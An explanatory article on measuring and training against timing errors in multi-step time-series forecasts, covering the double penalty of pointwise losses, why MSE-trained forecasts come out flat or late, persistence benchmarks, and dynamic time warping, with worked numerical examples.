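# Timing errors in multi-step time-series forecasts: how to measure them and how to train against them

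## What it means for a forecast to be right in shape but wrong in time

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, usually at equal intervals, such as a city's electricity demand every hour or a river's level every fifteen minutes. Forecasting a time series means estimating its future values from past ones, often with outside information such as a weather forecast. People mostly use these forecasts to anticipate events, such as a peak in demand or a sudden loss of wind power, and a forecast can get everything about an event right except its timing. Under the standard scores for forecasts, which are also the standard training targets for forecasting networks, a forecast with the right peak an hour late often scores worse than one with no peak at all.

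A model's horizon, written k, is the number of future steps it predicts. When k is 1, the forecast is a single number and has no shape. A multi-step forecast is a path of k numbers. Modellers produce it in one of two ways, and timing errors occur with both. In recursive forecasting, they train a model to predict one step ahead, then feed each prediction back in as if it were an observation. GraphCast, a neural weather model, predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead in this way, so a three-day forecast takes twelve passes (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025, *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*). In direct forecasting, the network outputs all k values in one pass. *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models* (Le Guen and Thome, 2019) calls the recursive approach the more common one, but cites a thorough comparison that favoured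 the direct approach.

Training a network means adjusting its parameters to make some measure of error, the loss, as small as possible on past examples. The usual losses are the mean squared error (MSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE). With $y_t$ for the outcome at step t and $\hat y_t$ for the forecast,

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}(\hat y_t-y_t)^2,\qquad \text{MAE}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}|\hat y_t-y_t|.$$

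Both are pointwise losses, so they compare the forecast for six o'clock only with the outcome at six o'clock. Shuffling the k steps in the same way for forecast and outcome changes neither loss. Since the losses don't account for seven o'clock being closer to six o'clock than midnight is, they give a forecast no credit for being only slightly off in time.

### Timing, amplitude and shape

An example outcome over eight steps is (0,0,1,4,1,0,0,0). The series is zero for two steps, peaks at 4 in step 4, and returns to zero by step 6.

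Suppose the outcome is (0,0,1,4,1,0,0,0). The forecast (0,0,0,1,4,1,0,0) has only a timing error, also called a shift, displacement or temporal misalignment, because it predicts the same event one step late. The forecast (0,0,0.5,2,0.5,0,0,0) has an amplitude error, because its peak comes at the right step but is half as high as it should be. Shape is the order and form of the rises, peaks and drops, whatever their exact timing. The forecast (0,0,2,2,2,0,0,0) has the wrong shape, because it has a plateau where there should be a peak, and shifting or rescaling it cannot produce the outcome.

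A timing error can be a constant shift or a local stretch or compression. In a constant shift, every part of the event is off by the same number of steps, so one number describes the error. In a local stretch or compression, the offset varies over the forecast. In the forecast (0,0,1,1,4,1,0,0), the rise begins on time but takes a step too long, so the peak and the fall come late. Similarly, a day-long forecast might place the morning peak on time but the evening peak two hours late. Shifting the whole forecast two hours earlier would correct the evening peak but make the morning peak two hours early. Correcting a varying offset requires matching the two series step by step, as dynamic time warping does. *Introducing the Temporal Distortion Index* (Frías-Paredes, Mallor and colleagues, 2016) uses this method to measure timing error in wind-power forecasts.

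Forecasts that are wrong only in timing are rare in practice. A conference abstract, *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification*, points out that location errors in weather forecasts never occur alone and usually come mixed with intensity errors and systematic bias.

### Wind ramps, load peaks and flood crests

A wind ramp is a large change in wind power over a short time. The Belgian Offshore Zone has eleven wind farms with a combined capacity of 2,262 megawatts. In *Evaluating the Prediction of Wind Power Ramping Events*, Meng, Smet and colleagues (2025) report that storms can raise or lower the zone's output by nearly half of that capacity, roughly 1,100 megawatts, within 30 minutes. Even excluding the days of strongest wind, they found 13 days in 2023 on which output fell by more than half of capacity within an hour. The grid operator has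 to cover such a drop from other sources. If the forecast ramp is the right size but an hour late, the operator plans enough reserve but has it ready too late, whereas a forecast that is on time but half the size leaves the operator with too little reserve.

A good average score is weak evidence of good ramp forecasts. Meng and colleagues compared several ways of turning a weather forecast into a power forecast. Two machine-learning methods had clearly lower MAE for power than a standard formula based on the turbines' power curve. They had no advantage for the change in power over one hour, with MAEs of 6.0% and 6.1% of capacity, compared with 5.9% for the formula. These differences are too small to rank the three methods, but they show that the gain in average accuracy did not carry over to ramps.

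Electricity demand has a daily peak, often in the evening, and utilities try to reduce it by discharging batteries or paying customers to use less. How well this works depends heavily on when the peak falls, which is why *Short Term Peak Timing Forecasting* (Shukla, 2023) treats forecasting the peak's timing as just as important as forecasting its size. Batteries hold limited energy, and *Predicting peak day and peak hour of electricity demand* notes that they may not be able to run at full power through all the high-load hours. Suppose a battery can run for two hours and demand peaks between six and eight. If the forecast has the right hours but a load 10% too low, the utility still discharges the battery at the right time, whereas a forecast that puts the peak between eight and ten leads it to discharge the battery while demand is falling.

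Some customers care even more about the hour. In the Texas market, according to Nixtla's *electricity peak forecasting*, a page of software documentation, a client's bill depends on its consumption during the 15-minute interval of each month from June to September when load on the whole grid is highest. A factory that can cut its use for an hour needs to know which hour, and hardly needs to know how high the peak will be. Competition organisers now treat forecasting the size of a peak and forecasting its timing as separate skills. *BigDEAL Challenge 2022 Qualifying Match Results* (2022) covers 78 teams that forecast a year of load for a US utility, with separate tracks for the hourly loads, the size of the 365 daily peaks and their timing.

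Seibert, Ehret and Zehe (2016) observe in *Disentangling timing and amplitude errors in streamflow simulations* that, for floods, errors of magnitude matter for defending dikes, while errors of timing are crucial for operating reservoirs. A dike crew needs to know whether the water will come over the top, but a reservoir operator has to make room before the crest arrives, so a forecast with the right crest height still disrupts the schedule if its timing is off by a day.

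The distinction also helps in fixing the model. If the simulated river rises through the right values but always too early, Seibert and colleagues would look at the parameters that govern how fast rain collects into the river and travels down it. A pointwise score hides this clue, because a small timing error on a steep rise produces a large error in size. In the eight-step example, the late forecast at step 5 is 4 and the outcome is 1, which looks like a fourfold overestimate even though the forecast peak is exactly the right height.

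### Hoffman's division of the error

Meteorologists had formalized this distinction by the mid-1990s. Weather forecasts are maps, so they can misplace events in space as well as in time, but the reasoning is the same. In *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors*, Hoffman and colleagues (1995) divided forecast error into displacement, amplitude and a residual. Their method first slides the forecast map until it best fits the analysis, which is the meteorologists' best reconstruction of the actual weather. The resulting drop in error is the displacement error. The method then multiplies the shifted map by the constant that most improves the fit, and the further drop is the amplitude error. The error that remains is the residual.

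The procedure works on a single series too. Suppose the forecast for the eight-step outcome is (0,0,0,2,8,2,0,0), one step late and twice too high. Its MSE is 7.25. Shifting it one step earlier lowers the MSE to 2.25, so displacement accounts for 5.0. Halving the shifted forecast then lowers the MSE to zero, so amplitude accounts for the other 2.25, leaving no residual.

*Removal of Distortion Error from an Ensemble Forecast* (Du, Mullen and Sanders, 2000) applied the method to a rainstorm over the United States in December 1987, splitting the forecast error into displacement, amplitude and a residual. The forecast, an average of 25 model runs, put the centre of the rain about 400 km too far to the south-southwest and made the heaviest rain about twice as heavy as it was. Displacement and amplitude together explained more than half of the total error. Du and colleagues thought better models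 could reduce these two errors, but were less hopeful about the residual, which lay in small-scale detail that is hard to predict. They also warned that the split depends on choices the analyst makes beforehand, such as the area over which to slide the map. A larger area typically leaves a larger residual.

A later version of the method let the displacement vary smoothly from place to place, much as a local stretch varies a shift in time. In *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors for Model Skill Assessment and Objective Analysis*, Hoffman (1998) tested it on the "Superstorm" of March 1993. A 60-hour forecast had placed the storm's centre too far to the west-northwest and made it about 30 hectopascals too weak. Smooth displacements, with a smooth correction added to the values, explained 88% of the error variance in sea-level pressure across the Northern Hemisphere. Because the fit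 uses the known outcome, this figure doesn't show how much of the error a forecaster could have removed. The split between displacement and value correction also depended on the variable. Around the storm, the pressure map needed a large correction to its values, while the map of upper-air heights relied more on displacement. "Timing error" and "amplitude error" therefore depend partly on the method used to separate them, and a diagnosis should name that method.

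Displacement also accounts for a large share of the error in other studies. *Unraveling positional and structural errors in numerical weather forecast models* (2021) attributes more than half of the error variance to misplaced weather features, in every region and at every lead time it examined, and about 25% to errors in their structure.

### The double penalty

A pointwise loss can score a forecast with the right shape, but one step late, worse than a forecast of all zeros. In the eight-step example, the outcome is (0,0,1,4,1,0,0,0) and the late forecast is (0,0,0,1,4,1,0,0), so the errors at steps 3 to 6 are 1, 3, −3 and −1. Their squares add up to 20, which gives an MSE of 2.5 over the eight steps. The forecast of zeros has errors of 1, 4 and 1, whose squares add up to 18, for an MSE of 2.25.

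| Forecast | Values | Sum of squared errors | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | (0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0) | 18 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| One step late | (0,0,0,1,4,1,0,0) | 20 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Two steps late | (0,0,0,0,1,4,1,0) | 34 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Three steps late | (0,0,0,0,0,1,4,1) | 36 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| On time, half height | (0,0,0.5,2,0.5,0,0,0) | 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.375 |
| On time, double height | (0,0,2,8,2,0,0,0) | 18 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

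Forecasters call this the double penalty because the score counts a misplaced event twice, once as a miss where the event happened and once as a false alarm where the forecast put it (Haiden and Lledó, 2023, *Verifying high-resolution forecasts*). When the two places do not overlap, as at three steps late, the error is exactly twice that of a flat forecast. At one and two steps late, the forecast event still covers part of the real one, which reduces the penalty. Switching to MAE does not help, because the flat forecast then wins by a wider margin. In the last row, a peak of 8 instead of 4 at the right moment has a lower error than the correct peak one step late.

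The size of the effect depends on the typical timing error relative to the width of the event. An hour's delay hardly matters for the slow daily swing of temperature, but it ruins a forecast of a half-hour wind ramp. The sum of squared errors equals $\sum \hat y_t^2+\sum y_t^2-2\sum \hat y_t y_t$. For a late copy of the outcome, the two squared terms are both 18, while for the flat forecast only the outcome's 18 remains. The late copy therefore has the lower error only if the overlap $\sum \hat y_t y_t$ exceeds 9. One step late, the overlap is 1×4 + 4×1 = 8, so the flat forecast scores better. For a broader hill such as (0,1,3,4,3,1,0,0), a copy that is one step late has an MSE of 1.5, against 4.5 for zeros. The flat forecast scores better only when the copy is at least two steps late, where the copy's MSE is 4.75.

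Published examples agree with the toy numbers. In *Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions*, an International Energy Agency expert group (Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues, 2019) drew one wind ramp and three faulty forecasts of it, with power on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast with the right ramp rate and duration but the wrong timing had an MAE of 0.08, compared with 0.06 for one with the wrong level and 0.05 for one with the wrong ramp rate. The group concluded that average error metrics generally favour smooth forecasts. Le Guen and Thome make the same point with a sudden drop. A forecast that never drops, one that drops slightly late and one that drops by slightly the wrong amount all have similar MSE, but only the first would give no warning to someone regulating a power supply.

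Sometimes the penalty reflects a real cost. Möhrlen and colleagues note that in energy trading a forecast informs a decision in every trading period, and the cost is usually proportional to the error in that period. A trader who sells a burst of wind power for the wrong hour is short in one hour and long in another, and may well pay twice, so the flat forecast can be cheaper. But the reservoir operator and the battery owner can still use a forecast to prepare for a peak when its timing is an hour off.

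The double penalty distorts the ranking of forecasts compared by MSE, and it also changes the forecasts themselves when models are trained on MSE. Subich and colleagues attribute the over-smooth output of neural weather models to the double penalty.

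## Why training on squared error makes forecasts flat or late

The data available when a forecast is made usually fit several futures, with the same event arriving at different times. A network that outputs a single path minimizes expected MSE by predicting the average of these futures, and averaging sharp peaks at different times gives a low, wide hump. For some series, the average future is close to the last observed value, so the forecast trails behind the outcome.

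### The average of the possible outcomes

Take a single future step with outcome $Y$ and forecast $x$, and write $\mu$ for the mean of $Y$ given the past. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(x-Y)^2]=(x-\mu)^2+\text{Var}(Y).$$

The forecaster cannot change the variance, so the best choice is $x=\mu$, the conditional mean. Over a horizon of k steps, MSE averages k such terms, each with its own forecast value. The best forecast is therefore the conditional mean at each step, and these k values need not form a path that could happen.

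Suppose the peak in the eight-step example, (0,0,1,4,1,0,0,0), is equally likely to come one step early, on time or one step late. The outcome at step 4 is then 1, 4 or 1, with an average of 2. At step 3 it is 4, 1 or 0, with an average of 1.67. Averaging every step this way gives the forecast in the first row below.

| Forecast | Values | Expected MSE | Expected MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three outcomes | (0, 0.33, 1.67, 2, 1.67, 0.33, 0, 0) | 1.03 | 0.67 |
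| Median at each step | (0,0,1,1,1,0,0,0) | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| Sharp peak in the middle | (0,0,1,4,1,0,0,0) | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Flat | (0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0) | 2.25 | 0.75 |

The average is half as high as the real peak and matches none of the three outcomes, yet its expected MSE is well below that of the sharp peak, which is exactly right one time in three. Even a network that has learned these probabilities perfectly will therefore output the average.

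Training on MAE makes the forecast worse in this example. The best forecast under absolute error is the median of the possible outcomes (Gneiting, 2009, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*), which here is a plateau of height 1, a quarter of the real peak's height. If the peak could fall on any of seven steps with equal probability, at most three of the seven outcomes would differ from zero at any given step. The median would then be zero everywhere, so a network trained on MAE would forecast no peak at all.

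The hump sharpens as the forecaster observes more steps. A zero at step 2 rules out the early peak, and the best forecast for steps 3 to 6 becomes (0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 0.5). If a 1 then appears at step 3, only the on-time peak remains and the forecast for step 4 is exactly 4. The same model's forecasts can therefore be flat at long range and sharp just before the event, without any change in the model's quality.

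The squares of the averaged forecast add up to 9.78, against 18 for each possible outcome. The difference, 8.22, is the forecast's expected sum of squared errors, and dividing it by eight gives the MSE of 1.03. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) prove the general version in *Expectations vs. Realities*. The variance of the outcome is the variance of the conditional mean plus the average variance that remains once the past is known. Whenever that remaining variance is above zero, the forecasts with the lowest MSE vary less than the outcomes do, so no deterministic forecaster can both minimise MSE and reproduce the spread of real values, even with a larger network or longer training.

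The gap usually widens with the horizon. Green and colleagues simulated a noisy dynamical system 1,000 times from each starting point to measure how much of the future variance could not be predicted from the past. In the cases they plotted, that share was 5% at 20 steps, 57% at 100 and 87% at 200. They also trained simple models on nine real datasets, including electricity, traffic and weather. Among models whose MSE was within 5% of the best, they looked for the one whose forecasts had the most realistic distribution of values. The median gain in realism was 17.3%, but the gain outweighed the loss in MSE in only about 31% of cases.

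The choice between direct and recursive forecasting also matters. Direct point forecasts had the lowest MSE in 60% of the comparisons but the most realistic distribution in only 6%. Recursive point forecasts had the lowest MSE in 19% and the most realistic distribution in 39%. Sampling one future at random from a probabilistic model also did well on realism, but almost never on MSE. A realistic distribution is weak evidence of good timing, because Green and colleagues' main measure pools the values at a given horizon and ignores when they occurred. A persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed value, has the same distribution as the outcome whenever the series is stable over time, so it would score almost perfectly despite being late at every turning point.

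### The best amplitude equals the correlation

A forecaster can also lower MSE by shrinking a badly timed event without correcting its timing. Suppose the forecast for the eight-step example is always a copy of the outcome one step late, and the forecaster can change its height but not its position. Multiplying the late copy by a factor $c$ gives a sum of squared errors of $18c^2+18-16c$, because the step-by-step products of the late copy and the outcome sum to 8. This is lowest at $c=4/9$, where the MSE falls from 2.5 to 1.81. The forecast is still one step late, and its peak has dropped from 4 to 1.78.

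Subich and colleagues give the general rule. Let the outcome have variance 1, and let the forecast have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the outcome, both with a mean of zero. The expected MSE is then

$$\sigma^2+1-2\sigma\rho,$$

which is lowest when $\sigma=\rho$. A forecast that correlates 0.6 with the outcome should vary 0.6 times as much. Its MSE is then 0.64, compared with 0.80 at full size and 1 for a flat line. When the correlation is below 0.5, a full-size forecast has a higher MSE than a flat line, even though it still carries information about the outcome.

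Both versions of the eight-step example fit the rule if correlation is measured around zero instead of the mean. The late copy's correlation with the outcome is 8/18, or 4/9, which is the factor found above. The averaged hump's correlation with the three possible outcomes is 0.74, and its root-mean-square size is 0.74 of theirs. The hump has the higher correlation because it spreads the event over the possible times as well as lowering it. Shrinking the sharp middle peak without spreading it would reduce its MSE only from 1.67 to 1.36.

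Rescaling a forecast changes its MSE but not its correlation with the actual values. If a new model has a lower MSE than the old one but the same correlation, the improvement may come only from a better degree of shrinkage.

### Fast cycles disappear first

Any series over a fixed window can be written as a sum of slow and fast sine waves. A shift in time changes the phase of each wave, which is its position within its cycle. An hour's delay shifts a 24-hour cycle by 15 degrees and a 6-hour cycle by 60 degrees.

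If the outcome is a sine wave of amplitude $A$ and the forecast is the same wave with a phase error $\varphi$, the MSE over a full cycle is

$$A^2(1-\cos\varphi).$$

A flat forecast has an MSE of $A^2/2$, the average square of the wave. It therefore does better than the full-size late wave once $\cos\varphi$ drops below one half, which happens when the delay exceeds 60 degrees, or a sixth of the period. That is four hours for a daily cycle and one hour for a 6-hour cycle. A late wave with a smaller amplitude does better than either. The correlation between the two waves is $\cos\varphi$, so the best amplitude is $A\cos\varphi$, which reaches zero only when the delay is a quarter of the period.

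Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, use the same formula for misplaced weather features, but say that leaving a feature out gives a lower MSE once the uncertainty in its position exceeds about half a wavelength. Part of the difference arises because they take the squared error from omission to be $A^2$, twice its average over a cycle. Even with $A^2$, the break-even would be a quarter of a wavelength. A forecast that is off by half a wavelength has troughs where the outcome has peaks, and its MSE is four times that of a flat line. Half a wavelength works better as a rule of thumb for the full width of the range of possible positions. If all positions in the range are equally likely, a full-size wave in the middle has a higher expected MSE than a flat line once the range is wider than about 0.6 wavelengths.

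In practice the timing error varies from one forecast to the next. Suppose it follows a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of $s$ hours. Averaging a wave of period $P$ over all these shifts leaves its phase unchanged and multiplies its amplitude by

$$e^{-\frac{1}{2}(2\pi s/P)^2}.$$

When $s$ is 2 hours, the best forecast keeps 87% of the amplitude of a 24-hour cycle and 11% of the amplitude of a 6-hour cycle. The table gives the errors in units of $A^2$, and a flat forecast has an error of 0.50 in every row.

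| Period of the cycle | Amplitude kept by the best forecast | MSE of the best forecast | MSE at full amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 87% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 12 hours | 58% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 6 hours | 11% | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| 3 hours | less than 0.1% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With this much uncertainty in its timing, a forecast of electricity demand would still show a convincing daily rise and fall, but it would lose most of the sharp evening peak, which depends on the faster cycles. The loss is easy to overlook on a plot of several days.

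### Amplitude and coherence in weather models

Subich and colleagues show that the same thing happens while a network trains. MSE splits exactly into contributions from each spatial scale, so the amplitude rule applies scale by scale. The correlation within one scale is called coherence, and MSE is lowest when the ratio of forecast to real amplitude at that scale equals the coherence.

Subich and colleagues trained a coarse version of GraphCast on MSE and tracked the temperature about 1.5 km above the ground, at wavelengths of around 400 km. After the network quickly adjusted from its initial random outputs, the amplitude ratio stayed close to the coherence throughout training on six-hour forecasts. The amplitude first fell, because the network learned to smooth this scale before it learned to predict it, and then partly recovered as coherence rose. When they extended training to forecasts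 of up to 72 hours, the smoothing increased with lead time.

These curves cover one variable at one scale, but they are hard to explain by a lack of network capacity, since the network's forecasts regained amplitude about as fast as they gained coherence. The network had learned nearly the best amount of smoothing for its level of skill.

Garg and colleagues found a similar pattern across architectures when they compared ten weather models with a reconstruction of the real atmosphere. After one day, nearly all the models had about the right energy (squared amplitude) at most scales. By day five, the seven models trained on MSE had less than half the real energy at wavelengths of about 500 km, and by day fifteen the shortfall had reached wavelengths of about 1,300 km. The three models trained on other losses kept their fine detail, though one, which generates random samples, had too much.

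The ten models also differ in data, size and training schedule, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss. In a cleaner test, Subich and colleagues retrained the same GraphCast network with a modified loss and restored much of the missing detail.

Garg and colleagues use their half-wavelength rule to infer a typical position error of at least 250 km from the day-five result. The averaging formula gives a much smaller number. If position errors are normally distributed and cause all of the smoothing, a standard deviation of about 66 km is enough to halve the energy at a wavelength of 500 km. The smoothing in an MSE-trained forecast can therefore come from fairly small position errors. By the same reasoning, a flattened peak in a load forecast doesn't mean that the model has no information about when the peak will come.

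### Why rolling forecasts trail the outcome

Late forecasts have the same cause as flat ones. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a random step that is zero on average. The future steps can't be predicted, so the conditional mean at every horizon is the last observed value. The persistence forecast, which repeats that value, therefore has the lowest expected MSE. Forecasting any other value $x$ raises the expected MSE by the squared distance between $x$ and the last observed value.

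*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) shows how different a forecast that repeats the last observed value looks in two common plots. Plotted from a single starting point, it is a horizontal line, which practitioners may mistake for a sign of a broken model. In a rolling evaluation, the forecaster issues a new forecast after each observation and plots it at the time it refers to. Together, these forecasts form a copy of the series, shifted to the right by the lead time. Many people find this second plot impressive because they judge the horizontal gap between the two curves, which is small. The error is the vertical gap, which can be large wherever the series is steep.

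Most real series are neither random walks nor pure noise. In a simple series that drifts back towards its mean, with a correlation of $r$ between neighbouring values, the best forecast $h$ steps ahead keeps a fraction $r^h$ of the last value's distance from the mean. With $r$ at 0.9, the forecast keeps 90% of that distance at one step, 53% at six steps and 28% at twelve. In a rolling plot, these forecasts are both late and flat. The amplitude rule holds here too, because $r^h$ is the correlation between the last observed value and the outcome.

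The length of the lag helps identify its cause. If six-hour-ahead forecasts trail the outcome by six hours and two-hour-ahead forecasts trail it by two, the model is mostly repeating the last observation. If every forecast is two hours late regardless of lead time, the cause is more likely a fault in the model's dynamics. For example, a river model may move water downstream too slowly.

### Comparing with a persistence forecast

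This kind of lag is hard to spot in the usual accuracy figures, because copying the last value already scores well on a slowly changing series. In a stationary series with correlation $\rho$ between the last value and the outcome, copying explains a share $2\rho-1$ of the variance. When $\rho$ is 0.95, copying explains 90% of the variance with no forecasting skill.

*Persistence Floors* (Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman, 2026) describes this problem in a network that predicted the next state of a navigation environment. The network explained 97.94% of the variance, but repeating the previous state explained 99.62%, so the network's squared error was 5.4 times as large.

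Hydrologists have a standard measure for this comparison, the Persistence Index, which de Vos and Rientjes (2005), in *Constraints of artificial neural networks for rainfall-runoff modelling*, used for river flow. With L for the lead time, it is

$$PI=1-\frac{\sum_t(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t(y_t-y_{t-L})^2}.$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast only as accurate as repeating the last value scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. It is best to compute the index separately for each lead time in a multi-step forecast. The error from repeating the last value usually grows with lead time, so a single index over the whole horizon mostly reflects the last steps and can hide that the model is copying the last value in the first few.

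However, a good index doesn't prove good timing. In the eight-step example, the forecast that is one step late is identical to one-step persistence, so its index is 0. Shrinking it to 4/9 of its height raises the index to 0.28, although it is still just as late, and even the flat forecast scores 0.10. A stricter benchmark is the last value pulled towards the mean by a factor fitted on the training data. This hardly matters when neighbouring values are very similar, but when their correlation is 0.5, copying the last value explains none of the variance and the shrunken copy explains 25%. For series with a daily or yearly pattern, Hewamalage and colleagues recommend a simple benchmark that repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle.

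Stock index forecasts show why the persistence benchmark matters. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) forecasts the next day's close of the S&P 500 with linear models and neural networks, using economic indicators and technical signals as well as past prices. Persistence had a root mean squared error of 53.16 index points, lower than the best network's average of 53.97 over 30 training runs and the linear models' 54.63 to 55.19. All the forecasts, including persistence, had a correlation of about 0.997 with the actual index, which on its own would suggest they were nearly perfect.

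Sitaula and Opitz then averaged the forecasts of ten networks and tested the difference from persistence over 966 trading days. Persistence was slightly more accurate, but the gap was small enough to be chance (p = 0.18 and 0.25 for the two types of network). They also describe how published studies can report much lower errors. One way is to report only the best of many training runs. Among their own 180 runs of the simplest recurrent networks, the best had an error of 52.99, just below persistence, although every configuration was worse than persistence on average. Another is to smooth the real prices before scoring the forecast against them. They estimate that these practices together can lower the reported error from about 55 points to 34.

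### When the lag is no fault of the model

If the series is close to a random walk, even the best possible forecast looks late when plotted. Removing the lag without adding information means moving the forecast away from the last value, which raises the expected MSE. In *Addressing Prediction Delays in Time Series Forecasting*, Jhin, Kim and Park (2024) call the lag prediction delay and train against it with a penalty on slopes. They use share prices as a leading example, but for such series a change of loss cannot supply information that the inputs lack.

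The lag is a fault when the inputs contain an early sign of the change and the model underuses it. For example, rain falls before a river rises. De Vos and Rientjes trained neural networks to forecast the flow of the Geer, a river in Belgium, from rainfall and previous flow. The forecasts from daily data were good, but those from hourly data came late. De Vos and Rientjes traced the lag to the previous flow values, which dominated the other inputs because flow changes little from one hour to the next.

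De Vos and Rientjes then replaced the previous flow with moving averages of flow and rainfall and a soil moisture estimate from a simple hydrological model, which also describe how wet the catchment was. The timing improved, but the overall fit got worse. A modeller who chose between the two networks by squared error would have kept the late one. They took this as a sign that squared error can undervalue timing, and suggested using several measures of performance during training.

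Comparing the predicted change since the last observation with the real change helps to show whether a forecast is late because of the data or because of training on MSE. A model that only repeats the last value can have a high correlation with the real level, but it predicts no change, so that correlation disappears in this comparison. If the predicted changes are unrelated to the real ones even after the modeller has added inputs that should lead the series, such as rainfall for a river or a weather forecast for wind power, the lag probably reflects the limits of the data. If they correlate clearly with the real changes but are much too small, the model has captured some of the upcoming movement, and training on MSE has shrunk its predictions of it.

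## Aligning a forecast with the outcome by dynamic time warping

To judge a forecast that predicts the right event at the wrong time, an evaluator first has to work out which part of the forecast corresponds to which part of the outcome. Dynamic time warping (DTW) does this by matching every step of the forecast with at least one step of the outcome, and vice versa, without going backwards in time. Of the matchings that obey these rules, it selects the one with the smallest total distance between matched values. One step may match several steps of the other series, which stretches or compresses time locally.

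Dynamic time warping (DTW) comes from speech recognition. People say the same word at different speeds, so Sakoe and Chiba (1978), in *Dynamic Programming Algorithm Optimization for Spoken Word Recognition*, set out to remove timing differences between two recordings and compare only what was left. That suits speech recognition, because a word spoken slowly is still the same word. In forecasting, timing matters, since a reservoir operator needs to know when the flood will arrive. The DTW distance leaves out the timing error, but the matching between forecast and outcome contains it.

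### Filling in the cost matrix

The calculation uses a table with one row for each outcome step and one column for each forecast step. The penalty for matching outcome step i with forecast step j is the squared difference between their values. A warping path is a list of matched pairs that runs from the top left corner, which pairs the first steps of both series, to the bottom right corner, which pairs their last steps.

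The path can move from one cell to the next in three ways. A diagonal move advances both series by one step. A move to the right advances only the forecast, so one outcome step matches more than one forecast step. A move down advances only the outcome, so one forecast step matches more than one outcome step.

Even for eight steps there are 48,639 possible paths, but nobody has to list them. Any path to a cell must arrive from the cell above it, to its left or diagonally above and to the left. The cheapest path to the cell therefore costs as much as the cheapest path to one of those three neighbours, plus the cell's own cost:

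$$D(i,j)=(y_i-\hat y_j)^2+\min\{D(i-1,j-1),\;D(i-1,j),\;D(i,j-1)\}.$$

A path can reach cells in the first row and column from only one neighbour. The DTW cost is $D(k,k)$, the value in the bottom right corner. *A Machine-Checked Theory of Dynamic Time Warping in Lean 4* (Maruthachalam, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this recursion always finds the lowest cost of any path.

The table below compares the outcome (0,0,1,4,1,0,0,0) with the forecast that is one step late. Each heading gives the step number, with the value in brackets, and bold cells mark the path with the smallest total mismatch.

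| Outcome \ Forecast | 1 (0) | 2 (0) | 3 (0) | 4 (1) | 5 (4) | 6 (1) | 7 (0) | 8 (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0) | **0** | **0** | 0 | 1 | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 (0) | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 9 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 4 (4) | 17 | 17 | 17 | 9 | **0** | 9 | 25 | 26 |
| 5 (1) | 18 | 18 | 18 | 9 | 9 | **0** | 1 | 2 |
| 6 (0) | 18 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 25 | 1 | **0** | 0 |
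| 7 (0) | 18 | 18 | 18 | 11 | 26 | 2 | **0** | 0 |
| 8 (0) | 18 | 18 | 18 | 12 | 27 | 3 | 0 | **0** |

In the cell for outcome step 4 and forecast step 4, the values are 4 and 1, so their squared difference is 9. The smallest neighbouring total is 0, in the cell above, so this cell's total is 9. In the next cell to the right, both values are 4, so their squared difference is 0. The diagonal neighbour's total is also 0, so this cell's total is 0.

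To recover the path, the program starts in the bottom right corner and repeatedly steps back to the neighbour with the smallest value. Here the path matches the outcome's values 1, 4 and 1 at steps 3 to 5 with the same values at steps 4 to 6 of the forecast. These cells lie one column to the right of the diagonal, so the forecast is one step late.

Several paths have a total cost of zero. They all match the event in the same way but match the zeros before and after it differently, and the program's tie-breaking rule determines which path it returns. The offset is therefore meaningful only at the event. The Temporal Distortion Index, which measures how far the path strays from the diagonal, has the same ambiguity on flat stretches.

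The table has k² cells, so doubling the horizon quadruples the work. Each forecast needs 9,216 cells at a horizon of 96 steps and 518,400 at 720 steps. Memory is less of a problem, because a program that needs only the cost can keep one row at a time.

### How the cost ranks the example forecasts

The forecasts that are one and two steps late both have a DTW cost of 0, while the flat forecast has a cost of 18, even though its squared error is lower than theirs. Warping can't reduce the flat forecast's cost, because each outcome step has to match some forecast step and all of those are zero.

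Dynamic time warping still penalizes errors in size. It gives 4.5 for the forecast with half the right height and 18 for the one with double the height, the same as squared error, because stretching time cannot bring a peak of 2 or 8 closer to 4.

DTW also reverses the preference for averaged forecasts. When the peak is equally likely to come one step early, on time or one step late, the averaged forecast has a DTW cost of 5.11 against each outcome, while a forecast with a sharp peak at the middle step has a cost of 0 against all three.

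However, the DTW cost does not distinguish a forecast that is one step late from one that is two steps late, or either from a perfect forecast. A persistence forecast, which repeats the last observation, is a late copy of the outcome, so its DTW cost is close to zero except for errors at the two ends of the series. A forecaster who ranked models by DTW alone could therefore choose a persistence model.

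### Edge effects

When the forecast is three steps late, it is (0,0,0,0,0,1,4,1) and the DTW cost rises from 0 to 3. The increase comes from the requirement that both series end together, not from the extra delay itself. After the path has matched the two peaks, the outcome's last three zeros can only match the forecast's final 1, and each match adds 1 to the cost. With one more step in the horizon, the forecast would end on a zero and the cost would be 0 again.

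When the forecast is four steps late, it ends on its peak, (0,0,0,0,0,0,1,4), and its cost is 27, compared with 18 for the flat forecast. The costs for delays of one to four steps are 0, 0, 3 and 27. The cost rises at three and four steps because the window ends before the forecast returns to 0.

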